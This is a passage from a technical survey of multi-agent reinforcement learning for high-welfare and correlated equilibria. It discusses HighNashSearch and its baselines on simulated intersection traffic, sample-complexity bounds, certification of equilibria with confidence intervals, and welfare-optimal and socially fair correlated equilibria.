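The proof treats J_j(π) as known exactly. If an implementation estimates it from simulations, it needs an additional margin for that error.

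With three or more agents, the guarantee also depends on how the punishers randomise. The algorithm treats them as a single opponent that can randomise over their joint actions. Suppose two punishers and a deviator each choose left or right, and the deviator fails only if both punishers choose the side it did not choose. The deviator succeeds with probability 1/2 if the punishers share a coin toss and both pick the same side, but with probability 3/4 if each punisher tosses its own coin. No other way of choosing independently guarantees a lower probability.

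Jothimurugan and colleagues define a separate punishment strategy for each agent, so the punishers may be unable to carry out the punishment the algorithm computed. The punishers could fix this by sharing random numbers that the deviator cannot see. A designer who programs all the cars could arrange this by choosing a different secret for each potential deviator and giving it to all the other cars.

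The guarantee also allows unacceptable punishments. The punishers minimise the deviator's chances of meeting its objective and disregard their own objectives. Since a car fails if it crashes, the best punishment may well be to drive into the deviator. The result is a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily a subgame-perfect one, and a designer of real cars would have to rule out such punishments separately.

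### What the guarantee leaves out

HighNashSearch is not guaranteed to find the highest possible welfare, and it can report that it found no ε-Nash equilibrium when one exists. This is mainly because it considers only the profiles it has trained. Suppose blue no longer has to stay a car length ahead. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that three cars can then succeed in equilibrium if blue stops in the middle of the intersection until green and orange catch up, which leaves no gap for black. But blue gains nothing by waiting, and the subgoals don't require it, so this profile is not among the candidates. The algorithm instead returns an equilibrium in which two cars succeed.

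Candidates also have to be deterministic until someone deviates. Suppose one agent wants two bits to match and the other wants them to differ. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy for both agents, but it is random, and HighNashSearch therefore finds nothing for a small ε.

The algorithm can even reject a good candidate because of the margin for error. With ε = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, if the estimates are within δ, a profile is certain to pass only if no agent can gain more than 0.04. If the most any agent can gain is between 0.04 and 0.06, the profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but the algorithm may reject it.

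The algorithm thus uses welfare to order the search, not as a condition that the result must meet. A designer who needs a welfare of at least 0.7 can stop the search when the ranking falls below that value. If the search has found nothing by then, such an equilibrium may still exist, whereas EVE can prove that none does for the deterministic games it accepts.

Other learning methods combine welfare and incentives from the start. *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, 2025) builds on PSRO, which repeatedly trains new strategies as responses to its current solution. The new version also trains a strategy to imitate high-welfare behaviour, and keeps each new response close to that strategy. It tended to find higher-welfare equilibria than ordinary PSRO in a bargaining game and a social dilemma.

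### The cost of samples and of the search

To keep the error in dev_j within δ, the algorithm needs at most on the order of

|S|³ |M|² |Q|⁴ |A| H⁴ / δ² · log(|S||A| / p)

samples. Here |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of joint actions, |M| the largest number of memory states in any candidate profile, and |Q| the largest number of states in any reward machine. This bound comes from the theorem on estimating the model. A later summary in the same paper prints 1/δ instead of 1/δ², but the theorem has the correct power, because the number of samples K for each state and joint action is itself proportional to 1/δ². Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples. The formula for K also implies that |Q|² would be enough in place of |Q|⁴.

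Even for a small game with 100 states, 16 joint actions, 10 steps, 4 memory states, 3 reward-machine states, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the formula gives K ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁵. In their experiments, Jothimurugan and colleagues set K to 1,000 by hand, so the guarantee does not apply to those runs. The bound is a worst case, and far fewer samples may be enough in practice.

Every part of the algorithm takes more computation as agents are added. If each car has six possible positions, four cars have 1,296 joint positions and eight have about 1.7 million. Since the bound contains the cube of the number of states, going from four cars to eight multiplies the bound by about two billion, before counting the additional joint actions.

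The number of edges to train also grows. For n agents with objectives of length |φ|, it is at most on the order of (|φ|² + 1)ⁿ. When each car has one subgoal, there are far fewer edges, but the number still grows exponentially. Across all groups, four cars have 175 edges, eight have 58,975 and twenty have more than a trillion.

Longer objectives increase the cost in two ways. The number of reward-machine states can grow as 2^|φ|, and the number of paths can grow faster still. The total running time is bounded by

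2^O(n|φ| log(n|φ|))

times a polynomial in |S|, |A|, H, 1/p and 1/δ.

Most of the exponential growth comes from the number of candidates. Once the algorithm has an estimated model, testing one profile takes time polynomial in the size of the games it has to solve. The search can end early if a profile near the top of the ranking passes. It takes longest when the agents' interests conflict, because it must then reject many high-welfare profiles before it finds a stable one. Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the application to shorten the list of candidates.

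## What HighNashSearch achieved on simulated traffic

In 2022, Jothimurugan and colleagues tested HighNashSearch on five versions of the intersection, with three to five cars. Each attempt to move forward succeeds with probability 0.95. They ran each algorithm ten times per version with a limit of 24 hours, and set ε to 0.06 and δ to 0.01. These games are small, with only 720 possible combinations of positions even for five cars.

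No car may crash, and the other goals differ by version:

- **Head start.** Two southbound cars start at position 3 and a westbound car at 2. Each southbound car wants to cross before the westbound one, which wants to cross before both of them.
- **Blue keeps ahead.** This is the running example with black, blue, green and orange.
- **Blue may wait.** The same four cars, but blue no longer has to stay a car length ahead of green and orange.
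- **Compatible order.** Southbound cars A and B and westbound car C all start at 3. A wants to cross before the other two, C wants to cross before B, and B only wants to cross. All three succeed if they cross in the order A, C, B.
- **Five-car race.** Two southbound cars start at 2 and 3, and three westbound cars at 2, 3 and 4. Each car wants to cross before every car on the other road.

### The two baselines

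NVI (Nash value iteration) estimates the transition probabilities by sampling, then applies essentially the PRISM-games procedure, keeping the equilibrium with the highest total at each state. It therefore has the weakness shown in the two-stage example, and Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy choice may not maximise welfare. Like HighNashSearch, NVI returns an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability given enough samples.

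MAQRM trains a separate learner for each car using Q-learning, which estimates the expected reward of every action in every state and updates the estimate after each step. Each learner receives all the cars' positions and progress towards their objectives, but it learns only the value of its own actions, while the other cars' behaviour keeps changing. The original method was for teams with a shared objective, and the adapted version is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

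The algorithms used similar numbers of samples for three cars (about 2 million) and four cars (11 to 15 million). With five cars, HighNashSearch used 62 million and NVI used 81 million.

### Results at the intersection

Each cell gives the average welfare and, in brackets, an estimate of the most any car could gain by deviating. The third column gives the largest number of cars that can succeed in the same run, whether or not their strategies form an equilibrium.

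| Version | Cars | Can succeed together | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 3 | 2 | 0.33 (0.00) | 0.32 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.51) |
| Blue may wait | 4 | 3 | 0.55 (0.01) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.12 (0.20) |
| Blue keeps ahead | 4 | 3 | 0.49 (0.00) | 0.45 (0.00) | 0.11 (0.22) |
| Compatible order | 3 | 3 | 0.90 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00) | 0.23 (0.39) |
| Five-car race | 5 | 3 | 0.58 (0.00) | 0.05 (0.01) | timed out |

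MAQRM produced low welfare, and in the head-start version at least one car could have deviated to raise its chance of success by about 51 percentage points.

HighNashSearch's welfare of 0.33 in the head-start version leaves little room for improvement. The westbound car can cross in two steps, before either southbound car can get in its way, so it can guarantee itself a success probability of at least 0.95² ≈ 0.90. Whenever it succeeds, the other two fail, so no exact equilibrium can have a welfare above about 0.37. In the five-car race, 0.58 is close to the maximum of 0.6, which requires all three westbound cars to succeed in every run.

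In the compatible-order version, NVI scored higher, but only four of its ten runs finished in time, while all of HighNashSearch's did. HighNashSearch's scores in that version varied a good deal (standard deviation 0.15), probably because only two cars succeeded in some runs. In the five-car race, seven of NVI's runs finished.

### Estimating the gain from deviating

The figures in brackets estimate the smallest ε for which each profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. To obtain them, Jothimurugan and colleagues fixed the strategies of all cars but one and used Q-learning to train the remaining car to succeed as often as possible. They repeated this for each car and took the largest gain.

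Q-learning may not find the best deviation, so apart from sampling noise the estimate is only a lower bound. It can miss a deviation that brings a gain only rarely, or only after several moves that look useless on their own.

The five-car race may contain an example. In HighNashSearch's profile, the westbound cars nearly always succeed, so the southbound cars nearly always fail. But the front southbound car could enter the intersection on the first step. It would succeed if its own move works, the front westbound car's move fails, and it then gets out in time. Under the published rules, the probability of this is about 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045. Otherwise the two cars usually crash, but the southbound car would nearly always have failed anyway. The estimated gain should therefore be about 0.045, not the reported 0.00.

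A gain of 0.045 is just within the check's limit of ε − δ = 0.05. With ε = 0.05 the limit would be 0.04, so the check should reject this profile.

### The three-car equilibrium that the search misses

If blue may wait, it can close the gap that black exploits in the running example by staying in the intersection for one extra step. When no moves fail, the cars' positions are as follows:

| Step | Blue | Green | Orange | In the intersection |
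|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | nobody |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | blue |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | blue |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | green |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | orange |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nobody |

If black enters at any step from 1 to 4, it crashes. By step 5, green and orange are across. Black therefore has no profitable deviation, and the other three cars succeed, so this is an equilibrium with a welfare of 3/4. The equilibrium needs no punishment, since the other cars can keep to their plan. If moves can fail, black can gamble on a failure, but that works less than one time in twenty.

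HighNashSearch trains its candidates before it checks incentives, so it misses this profile and typically returns one in which two cars succeed. The black car stays parked during training, so blocking the intersection brings no extra reward. On paths where the blue car's crossing is a separate subgoal, waiting even reduces the reward, because training discounts later rewards.

The check detects that black can exploit the gap, but HighNashSearch then discards the profile instead of retraining it to account for that deviation. Punishments begin too late to repair the profile, so the agreed profile has to include the blocking from the start.

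Some runs may have found the better equilibrium by luck. The average welfare in this version was 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.10, which is exactly what eight runs at 0.5 and two at 0.75 would produce. Luck could play a part because one of the candidates treats all three crossings as a single subgoal. That subgoal is complete only when orange is across, at step 5 at the earliest, and blue's extra step in the intersection doesn't delay this, so little steers the learner towards either behaviour. The paper gives only averages, so this explanation is a guess. Jothimurugan's 2023 thesis repeats the results and leaves the problem to future work.

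### Why NVI's welfare collapses

When blue may wait, NVI's welfare is only 0.04. Judging from the rules of the game, this is probably because NVI chooses the continuation before it evaluates the first step. Once blue is in the intersection, the best continuation is for it to stay there until green and orange catch up, so that three cars succeed and black fails.

Black therefore gains nothing by waiting, so it tries to enter on the first step, which may help it if blue's move fails. Blue fails if black crosses first, so blue tries to enter too. With a probability of about 0.90, both moves succeed and the cars crash. Green and orange then fail as well, because black would either stay in the intersection, where they would hit it, or drive on and cross before them.

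Blue enters alone with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, after which three cars can succeed. Black enters alone with the same probability, after which only black succeeds. The expected welfare is about

(0.0475 × 3 + 0.0475 × 1) / 4 ≈ 0.05,

which is close to the reported 0.04. For the five-car race, the same reasoning gives (0.0475 × 3 + 0.0475 × 2) / 5 ≈ 0.05, which matches the reported figure.

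If blue has to keep ahead, it can't block the intersection. Black can wait for one step and then follow blue across, so it has no reason to risk a crash. Restricting blue in this way therefore raises NVI's welfare from 0.04 to 0.45. The same weakness loses the agents nearly all of the achievable welfare here, compared with a third in the two-stage example.

### Single-lane and grid tasks

The extended version of the paper adds two environments. In the first, three agents move along a single lane, and each attempt to move forward fails with probability 0.05. In the second, two agents start in opposite corners of a 4×4 grid and must avoid each other. From the third grid task on, each task extends the previous one.

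| Task | HighNashSearch | NVI | MAQRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Single lane* | | | |
| All agents reach the end | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent 1 finishes before agent 0; agent 2 finishes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Agent 1 finishes before agent 0; all finish | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Agents 0 and 1 race and only the winner succeeds; agent 2 finishes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Agent 0 reaches the midpoint before agent 1, but agent 1 finishes before agent 0; all finish | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
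| The same, but agent 2 also finishes before agent 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| *Grid* | | | |
| Swap corners | 0.95 | 1.00 | timed out |
| Visit one of the other two corners | 0.99 | 1.00 | timed out |
| Then go to the corner opposite the start | 0.98 | 1.00 | timed out |
| Then swap corners | 0.94 | 0.94 | timed out |
| Then swap corners again | 0.86 | 0.13 | timed out |

Welfare alone can be misleading. In the race between agents 0 and 1, MAQRM's welfare of 0.63 is close to HighNashSearch's 0.67, but by the paper's estimate one of MAQRM's agents could gain 0.57 by deviating. For HighNashSearch and NVI, the estimated gains were 0.00 on all eleven tasks.

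Jothimurugan and colleagues conclude that NVI does about as well as HighNashSearch when all agents can succeed together. That holds for seven of these tasks, and NVI does slightly better on the simplest grid task. But it doesn't hold for the two single-lane tasks with a midpoint or for the longest grid task. HighNashSearch's scores on those three tasks show that all agents can succeed together at least most of the time, yet NVI's welfare is between 0 and 0.33. The paper does not explain these failures.

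HighNashSearch beat NVI by more than 0.3 on six of the 16 specifications and was within 0.08 of it on the other ten. HighNashSearch also finished every run, while NVI ran out of time in some runs on six specifications. The comparison does not include any method that searches for the best equilibrium of the whole game, so for most of the specifications it is unknown how far HighNashSearch's welfare falls below that of the best equilibrium.

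### Later work

Two papers from late 2026 discuss HighNashSearch, but both take a different approach from it. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes it as a bespoke procedure only for high-welfare equilibria and does not test it. The paper's goal is an equilibrium in which a particular agent succeeds with at least a given probability, which high total welfare does not ensure.

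One of their algorithms, Nash-Q, chooses the equilibrium with the highest total at each state, as NVI does, but it learns the payoffs directly instead of first estimating the transition probabilities. It finished only one of eight test games, a repeated stag hunt, and ran out of time after 96 hours on the other seven. Adalat and colleagues also point out that choosing by the total can leave some agents below their required probability, because high payoffs for others make up for it.

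Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, criticise methods such as HighNashSearch for considering only rational opponents. This matters in the three-car equilibrium, where the black car has little reason to enter the intersection but can ruin the run for everyone if it does.

SLICR instead learns how to respond to different opponents. In one example, a ship has to reach port without meeting a pirate, and neither can see the other. A pirate could be waiting on any route, so no single route is always safe, but for any given pirate strategy there may be a route that avoids the pirate. SLICR therefore trains the ship to infer the pirate's strategy from limited observations and adapt. Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested it on a predator-prey game, simulated football and a combat game, and report improvements of up to 90% over a method that models opponents without a formal specification.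 They aim for one side to meet its specification, so the results don't measure total welfare.

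## Checking strategies learned without a model

A learning algorithm returns a strategy profile, but the designer still has to check whether any agent would gain by deviating from it. A designer who knows the transition probabilities and every agent's strategy can calculate this exactly. With only a simulator, the designer can measure how often each agent succeeds, but showing that no agent could do better is much harder.

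### Fixing all strategies but one

To check a profile exactly, we fix the strategies of all agents but one. Their behaviour then becomes part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces a Markov decision process. We find the highest payoff this agent can reach by working backwards from the last step. The profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no agent can beat the payoff it already gets.

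In the radio channel with two slots, for example, suppose both users plan to transmit in the first slot. Each succeeds with probability 0.5. If we fix user 2's plan, user 1 can wait for the second slot, which it has to itself, and succeed with probability 1. It gains 0.5, so the profile is not an equilibrium. The check doesn't involve one-shot games or a choice between equilibria.

*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies how much computation this check requires. The games end after a fixed number of steps, and each agent tries to reach one of its target states. Each strategy is a finite-state machine that may randomise its actions. A state of the decision process therefore consists of the game's state, the memory state of every agent's strategy and the current step. Ten strategies with four memory states each have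 about a million combinations of memory states.

Checking a Nash equilibrium in these games is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be done in exponential time but not in polynomial time. For a fixed number of agents, however, the calculation takes time polynomial in the numbers of game states, memory states and steps.

### Why subgame perfection is easier to check

Subgame-perfect equilibrium is the stricter concept, but Rajasekaran and Vardi show that checking it takes only polynomial memory. Problems that can be solved in polynomial memory are never harder than EXPTIME-complete ones, and most researchers believe they are easier.

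If a profile is not subgame perfect, there is some history after which an agent can gain by changing one action and then returning to its old strategy. To refute subgame perfection, an algorithm can guess this history and action, then compare the agent's chances with and without the change. It does not need to store the whole decision process.

One such improvement may not refute a Nash equilibrium. Suppose user 1 transmits in the first slot and never transmits later if it misses that slot, while user 2 waits and transmits in the second. Both succeed with certainty, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if both users had waited in the first slot, user 1 could raise its chance of success from 0 to 0.5 by transmitting in the second. This refutes subgame perfection but not the Nash equilibrium, because user 1 already succeeds with certainty from the start. A deviation that helps from the start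 may require changes at exponentially many points, so the algorithm has to solve the whole decision process.

The hardness proof relies on extremely small gains from deviating. In its game, the profile gives one agent a payoff of 1 − 0.25^(F−1), where F is the number of steps. The agent can instead start a simulation of a computer whose memory is spread over the other agents' strategies. If the computer accepts its input, the agent can get 1. If not, it gets at most 1 − 0.5^(F−1), which is less than the profile gives it. Deciding whether the agent should deviate is thus as hard as deciding whether the computer accepts, but the agent can gain at most 0.25^(F−1). With a tolerance such as ε = 0.05, the profile would pass whether or not the computer accepts, so the proof does not show whether an approximate check is equally hard.

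### From a formula to a final reward

Nobody can write down the decision process without the transition probabilities. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) introduced Almanac, an early learning algorithm for several agents with temporal-logic specifications. Almanac maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities that several LTL formulas hold. All agents receive this sum as a shared reward, so the method leaves individual incentives aside. A strategy profile that maximises the sum is an equilibrium among agents whose objective is the sum, but an agent with its own objective might still deviate.

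Hammond and colleagues tested Almanac on small random games with known transition probabilities. They passed the learned profiles to PRISM, the model checker that PRISM-games builds on, and compared the results with the true optimum. The average shortfall ranged from 0.01 to 0.54, depending on the numbers of states, agents and formulas. Simulation could not have replaced PRISM, because a run that satisfies "always p" throughout a simulation can still violate it later.

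Adalat and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating formulas on episodes of limited length. Each agent has a formula and a threshold, such as "reach the goal without a collision, with probability at least 0.75". They look for an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε = 0.05, in which one chosen agent meets its threshold.

For learning, they translate each formula into a finite automaton that reads the episode step by step. The automaton for "F breach ∧ G ¬collision" needs three states:

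- No breach or collision has happened yet.
- A breach has happened, without a collision.
- A collision has happened, so the formula can no longer hold.

The agent receives a reward of 1 if the episode ends in the second state and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals its probability of success. (The reward machines in HighNashSearch instead give rewards during the run.) The learner also sees the automaton's current state, so it does not have to remember whether a breach has happened.

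Translating a formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, but Adalat and colleagues note that existing tools translate typical objectives in milliseconds. A more practical difficulty is that a single reward at the end gives the learner little guidance, so they also replay recorded episodes as if the automaton had started in a different state, for example with the breach already achieved.

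Discounting can distort this reward when episodes vary in length. With a discount factor of 0.99, certain success at step 100 is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, while a 50% chance of success at step 10 is worth 0.45, so the learner would choose the less reliable strategy. Adalat and colleagues prove that a factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) keeps the distortion below ξ in episodes of at most H steps. For H = 100 and ξ = 0.05, this minimum is about 0.9995. They used 0.99 in their pursuit games, which last up to 100 steps, but measured success afterwards without discounting.

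### A confidence interval for satisfaction

Once training is over, the designer can fix the profile, run n new episodes and count how often an agent's formula holds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability lies within

ρ = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and

ρ = √( 3.689 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.043.

Certifying a threshold of 0.8 therefore requires an agent to succeed in at least 84.3% of the episodes. A lower frequency is inconclusive unless the upper end of the interval falls below 0.8. The margin has to be wider to certify several agents at once, about 0.047 for two agents and 0.050 for four.

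The margin does not depend on the size of the game or on the learning algorithm. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 episodes. The episodes must be new, because a designer who picks the best of many profiles on the same episodes will tend to pick one that did well by chance.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues trained several learning algorithms five times each on eight games. Four are pursuit games on a slippery grid, with one guard and one or two intruders. In the "classic" version the guard protects a goal, and in the "capture" version it tries to catch an intruder. The other four are a repeated stag hunt and three grid games in which agents collect coins, harvest apples or claim territory.

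For each game, they selected the algorithm and agent with the highest success rate, then tested the five resulting profiles on 1,000 new episodes each. The table gives that agent's average. A run counts as certified if the agent's lower bound, computed with the wider margin for all agents at once, reaches its threshold. The gain is the improvement that a search for deviations found, summed over all agents.

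| Game | Selected agent's goal | Threshold | Success | Runs certified | Gain found | Agents certified in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, 2 agents | guard: keep the intruder from the goal | 0.1 | 0.979 | 5 of 5 | 0.000 | 1 of 2 |
| Capture, 2 agents | intruder: avoid the guard and collisions | 0.5 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 | 0.000 | 1 of 2 |
| Classic, 3 agents | intruder: reach the goal without a collision | 0.1 | 0.975 | 5 of 5 | 0.008 | 2 of 3 |
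| Capture, 3 agents | intruder: avoid the guard and collisions | 0.8 | 0.969 | 5 of 5 | 0.002 | 2 of 3 |
| Coins | collect a coin of its own colour first | 0.4 | 0.503 | 5 of 5 | 0.044 | 2 of 2 |
| Stag hunt | hunt stag together twice running, then always match | 0.9 | 1.000 | 5 of 5 | 0.000 | 2 of 2 |
| Commons harvest | get an apple and never be zapped | 0.8 | 0.817 | 3 of 5 | 0.206 | 0 of 4 |
| Territory | make the first claim | 0.25 | 0.923 | 5 of 5 | 0.031 | 1 of 2 |

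In Commons harvest, the average success rate of 0.817 exceeds the threshold of 0.8, but the interval around it runs from 0.774 to 0.860, so it does not certify the threshold. A certificate also applies to one profile, not to an average of five, and only three of the five profiles passed individually.

The table covers only the most successful agent in each game, so it gives little information about the group. In commons harvest, the other three agents succeeded with probabilities of 0.608, 0.005 and 0.001. Average welfare was about 0.36, although the four goals do not conflict. The coins game and the stag hunt were the only games in which all agents met their thresholds in every run.

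Some thresholds are impossible to meet in equilibrium. In the two-agent capture game, the guard is supposed to catch the intruder with probability at least 0.3. Adalat and colleagues calculated that the intruder can hold this probability to about 0.130 whatever the guard does. If the guard caught the intruder with probability above 0.18, the intruder could gain more than 0.05 by deviating, so training cannot produce a 0.05-equilibrium that meets the guard's threshold.

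### Searching for profitable deviations

The certificates cover only how often the agents succeed under the learned profile. Adalat and colleagues look for deviations with much the same test as Jothimurugan and colleagues, training one agent at a time against the frozen strategies of the others. Each agent starts from its current strategy, and they add up the agents' gains instead of taking the largest. If the total exceeds 0.05, they train the whole profile for up to 25% longer.

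A total of 0.000 means only that a short search found nothing. In commons harvest, each search had 1,536 steps, about one and a half full-length episodes, while the original training had roughly 200,000. The tests after each search were also too short to be precise. With 32 episodes and four agents, the margin of error on an agent's gain is about 0.56, more than ten times the tolerance of 0.05. Adalat and colleagues acknowledge that small totals do not establish stability.

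Large totals are not conclusive either. The gain of 0.206 in commons harvest could be one agent gaining 0.206 or four gaining about 0.05 each, and much of it could be noise. Even without noise, a total above 0.05 does not rule out a 0.05-equilibrium. If two agents can gain 0.03 each, the total is 0.06, but neither gain exceeds the tolerance.

The two-agent capture game shows that the search can miss a substantial gain. Since the guard's objective is essentially the opposite of the intruder's, the guard can also achieve the value of 0.130 against any intruder. Under the learned profiles, its measured success rate was 0.000, with an upper bound of 0.047. The guard could therefore gain at least 0.08 by changing its strategy, so these profiles are not 0.05-equilibria, yet the search reported a gain of 0.000. The search probably failed because the guard almost never catches the intruder, so nearly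 every practice episode ends with a reward of 0 and gives the search nothing to learn from.

In the stag hunt, the satisfaction certificate also proves stability. Both agents succeeded in essentially every episode, and the lower bound on each agent's probability of success was 0.953. No probability can exceed 1, so neither agent can gain more than 0.047 by deviating, which is within the tolerance. This argument works only when every agent is almost certain to succeed.

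### How the highest total can leave an agent below its threshold

The stag hunt profile came from Nash-Q, which finished no other game. Like NVI, Nash-Q picks the equilibrium with the highest total at each state. In a tie, it picks the one that is best for the worst-off agent.

Suppose each of two agents needs a success probability of at least 0.5, and the current state has two equilibria, with success probabilities (0.95, 0.30) and (0.60, 0.60). Nash-Q picks the first because its probabilities add up to 1.25, compared with 1.20 for the second. Agent 2 then misses its threshold, although the second equilibrium would meet both thresholds.

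In a longer game, excluding equilibria that miss a threshold would not solve the problem, because the threshold applies to the probability at the start, which is an average over many possible later states. An agent that needs 0.5 overall can accept 0.1 after one event if it gets 0.9 after another that is equally likely. How much the agent needs in one state therefore can't be determined by a rule that considers each state separately.

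Near-ties in total payoff can also prevent Nash-Q from converging. If the equilibria were (0.95, 0.30) and (0.65, 0.60), both totals would be 1.25, and small errors in the estimates could make the algorithm keep switching between them. Adalat and colleagues prove that Nash-Q converges to an equilibrium if, among other conditions, small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the selected payoffs. Even when it converges, the designer has to test the thresholds separately.

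### The price of certifying stability

A guarantee of stability has to cover every alternative strategy, not just the profile in use. HighNashSearch estimates the transition probabilities to give a probabilistic guarantee of this kind, but its experiments used too few samples for the guarantee to apply. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) takes a similar approach but continues sampling until its guarantee holds.

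Their algorithm keeps an error bound on every estimated transition distribution. It directs both agents towards joint actions it has tried too rarely, until the largest possible error in any payoff is at most ε/4. It then looks for a profile that is an ε-equilibrium under all transition probabilities within the error bounds. With high probability, the true transition probabilities are within these bounds, so the profile is also an ε-equilibrium of the real game. If no such profile exists, the algorithm reports that the game has no exact equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the current state.

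The method covers only two agents and requires knowledge of the states, the rewards and which transitions are possible. In four small test games with ε = 0.2, it used between 5.9 million and 43 million samples, with the lowest number for a game with four states and four joint actions. By comparison, 1,000 episodes are enough to measure an agent's success rate to within 0.043 in a game of any size.

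He and Parker also guarantee that total welfare is within ε of the best exact equilibrium in such strategies, if one exists. This guarantee assumes a solver that finds the best equilibrium of the estimated game. In their experiments, they take PRISM-games' answer as the true optimum, so the tests could not reveal any welfare lost by choosing equilibria one stage at a time.

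## Correlated equilibria and fairness between agents

In the equilibria considered so far, each agent chooses its action independently, even when it randomises. Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that agents can sometimes do better if a shared device draws a joint action at random and recommends each agent's part to it. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating from its recommendation. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) added correlated equilibria to PRISM-games in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, along with social fairness, a criterion that ranks equilibria by how similar the agents' payoffs are.

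### A signal in the game of chicken

Two cars approach a junction, and each can go or yield.

| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the two pure Nash equilibria, one car goes and the other yields, for a total payoff of 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each car yields with probability 2/3. Both actions then give a car an expected payoff of 14/3, so the expected total is about 9.33.

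Now suppose a device recommends that both cars yield with probability 1/2, that only A goes with probability 1/4, and that only B goes with probability 1/4. Each car sees only its own recommendation. If both obey, each expects 6/2 + 7/4 + 2/4 = 5.25, for a total of 10.5. Car A has no reason to disobey:

- If A's recommendation is to go, A knows that B's is to yield. Going gives 7 and yielding gives 6.
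- If A's recommendation is to yield, B's is to yield with probability 2/3 and to go with probability 1/3. Yielding gives (2/3)·6 + (1/3)·2 = 14/3, and going gives (2/3)·7 = 14/3.

The same holds for B, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

If both cars always yielded, the total would be 12. But each car would then know that the other was about to yield, and would go, for 7 instead of 6. More generally, suppose the device recommends that both yield with probability q and splits the remaining probability equally between the two unequal outcomes. A car obeys a recommendation to yield only if

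6q + 2·(1 − q)/2 ≥ 7q,

which means q ≤ 1/2. The total is 9 + 3q, so q = 1/2 is the best choice. A general formula for games of chicken, which Forges and Ray (2024) give in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, leads to the same probabilities.

Each car must see only its own recommendation. If both cars saw the whole draw, they would obey only when the recommended actions formed a Nash equilibrium, so the total could not exceed 9.33. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call the signal "public", but their definition gives each agent its own part.

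### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

Let p(a) be the probability that the device recommends the joint action a. In a one-shot game, the welfare-optimal correlated equilibrium is the solution of a linear program:

maximise Σₐ p(a) · Σᵢ uᵢ(a)

subject to, for every agent i and every two of its actions b and c,

Σ p(b, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1. Each inequality means that an agent whose recommendation is b does not gain by choosing c. For car A and the recommendation to yield, the inequality is

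−p(yield, yield) + 2·p(yield, go) ≥ 0,

and the best device satisfies it with equality.

The payoffs are known numbers, so the constraints and the total payoff are linear in p. In a Nash equilibrium the agents must also choose independently, which makes p(a) a product of their separate probabilities. This extra condition is not linear, and it splits the solutions into disconnected pieces. For example, a coin toss between the two pure equilibria of chicken is not a Nash equilibrium, because no pair of independent strategies produces it. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so a solver can find the best one without listing the others. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the linear constraints, so the best correlated equilibrium has a total payoff at least as high as that of the best Nash equilibrium.

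A computer can solve the program in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, whereas finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard even for two agents. The table gives the times, in seconds, that Kwiatkowska and colleagues reported for randomly generated one-shot games, with a limit of 30 minutes. "Fairest" refers to their social fairness criterion.

| Type of game | Agents | Actions per agent | Best Nash | Best correlated | Fairest correlated |
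|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 | 10 | 5.8 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| Majority voting | 3 | 4 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Covariant | 3 | 4 | 598.5 | 0.08 | 2.9 |
| Covariant | 8 | 3 | over limit | 22.8 | over limit |
| Covariant | 10 | 2 | over limit | 1.2 | over limit |

The linear program still has a variable for every joint action, 6,561 of them for eight agents with three actions each.

The program also gives the designer more freedom in specifying welfare. A crash probability of at most 1% and a minimum expected payoff for each agent are both linear conditions on p, so a designer could add them. PRISM-games only lets its users choose between the highest sum and the smallest gap.

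### Social fairness

A socially fair equilibrium has the smallest difference between the highest and lowest payoffs among all equilibria. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate it with three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3. A car gets 5 for crossing safely and −5 for yielding. If all three yield, each gets −10. A car involved in a crash loses 100 or 1,000, depending on which car had the right of way.

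| Equilibrium | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum (Nash and correlated) | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
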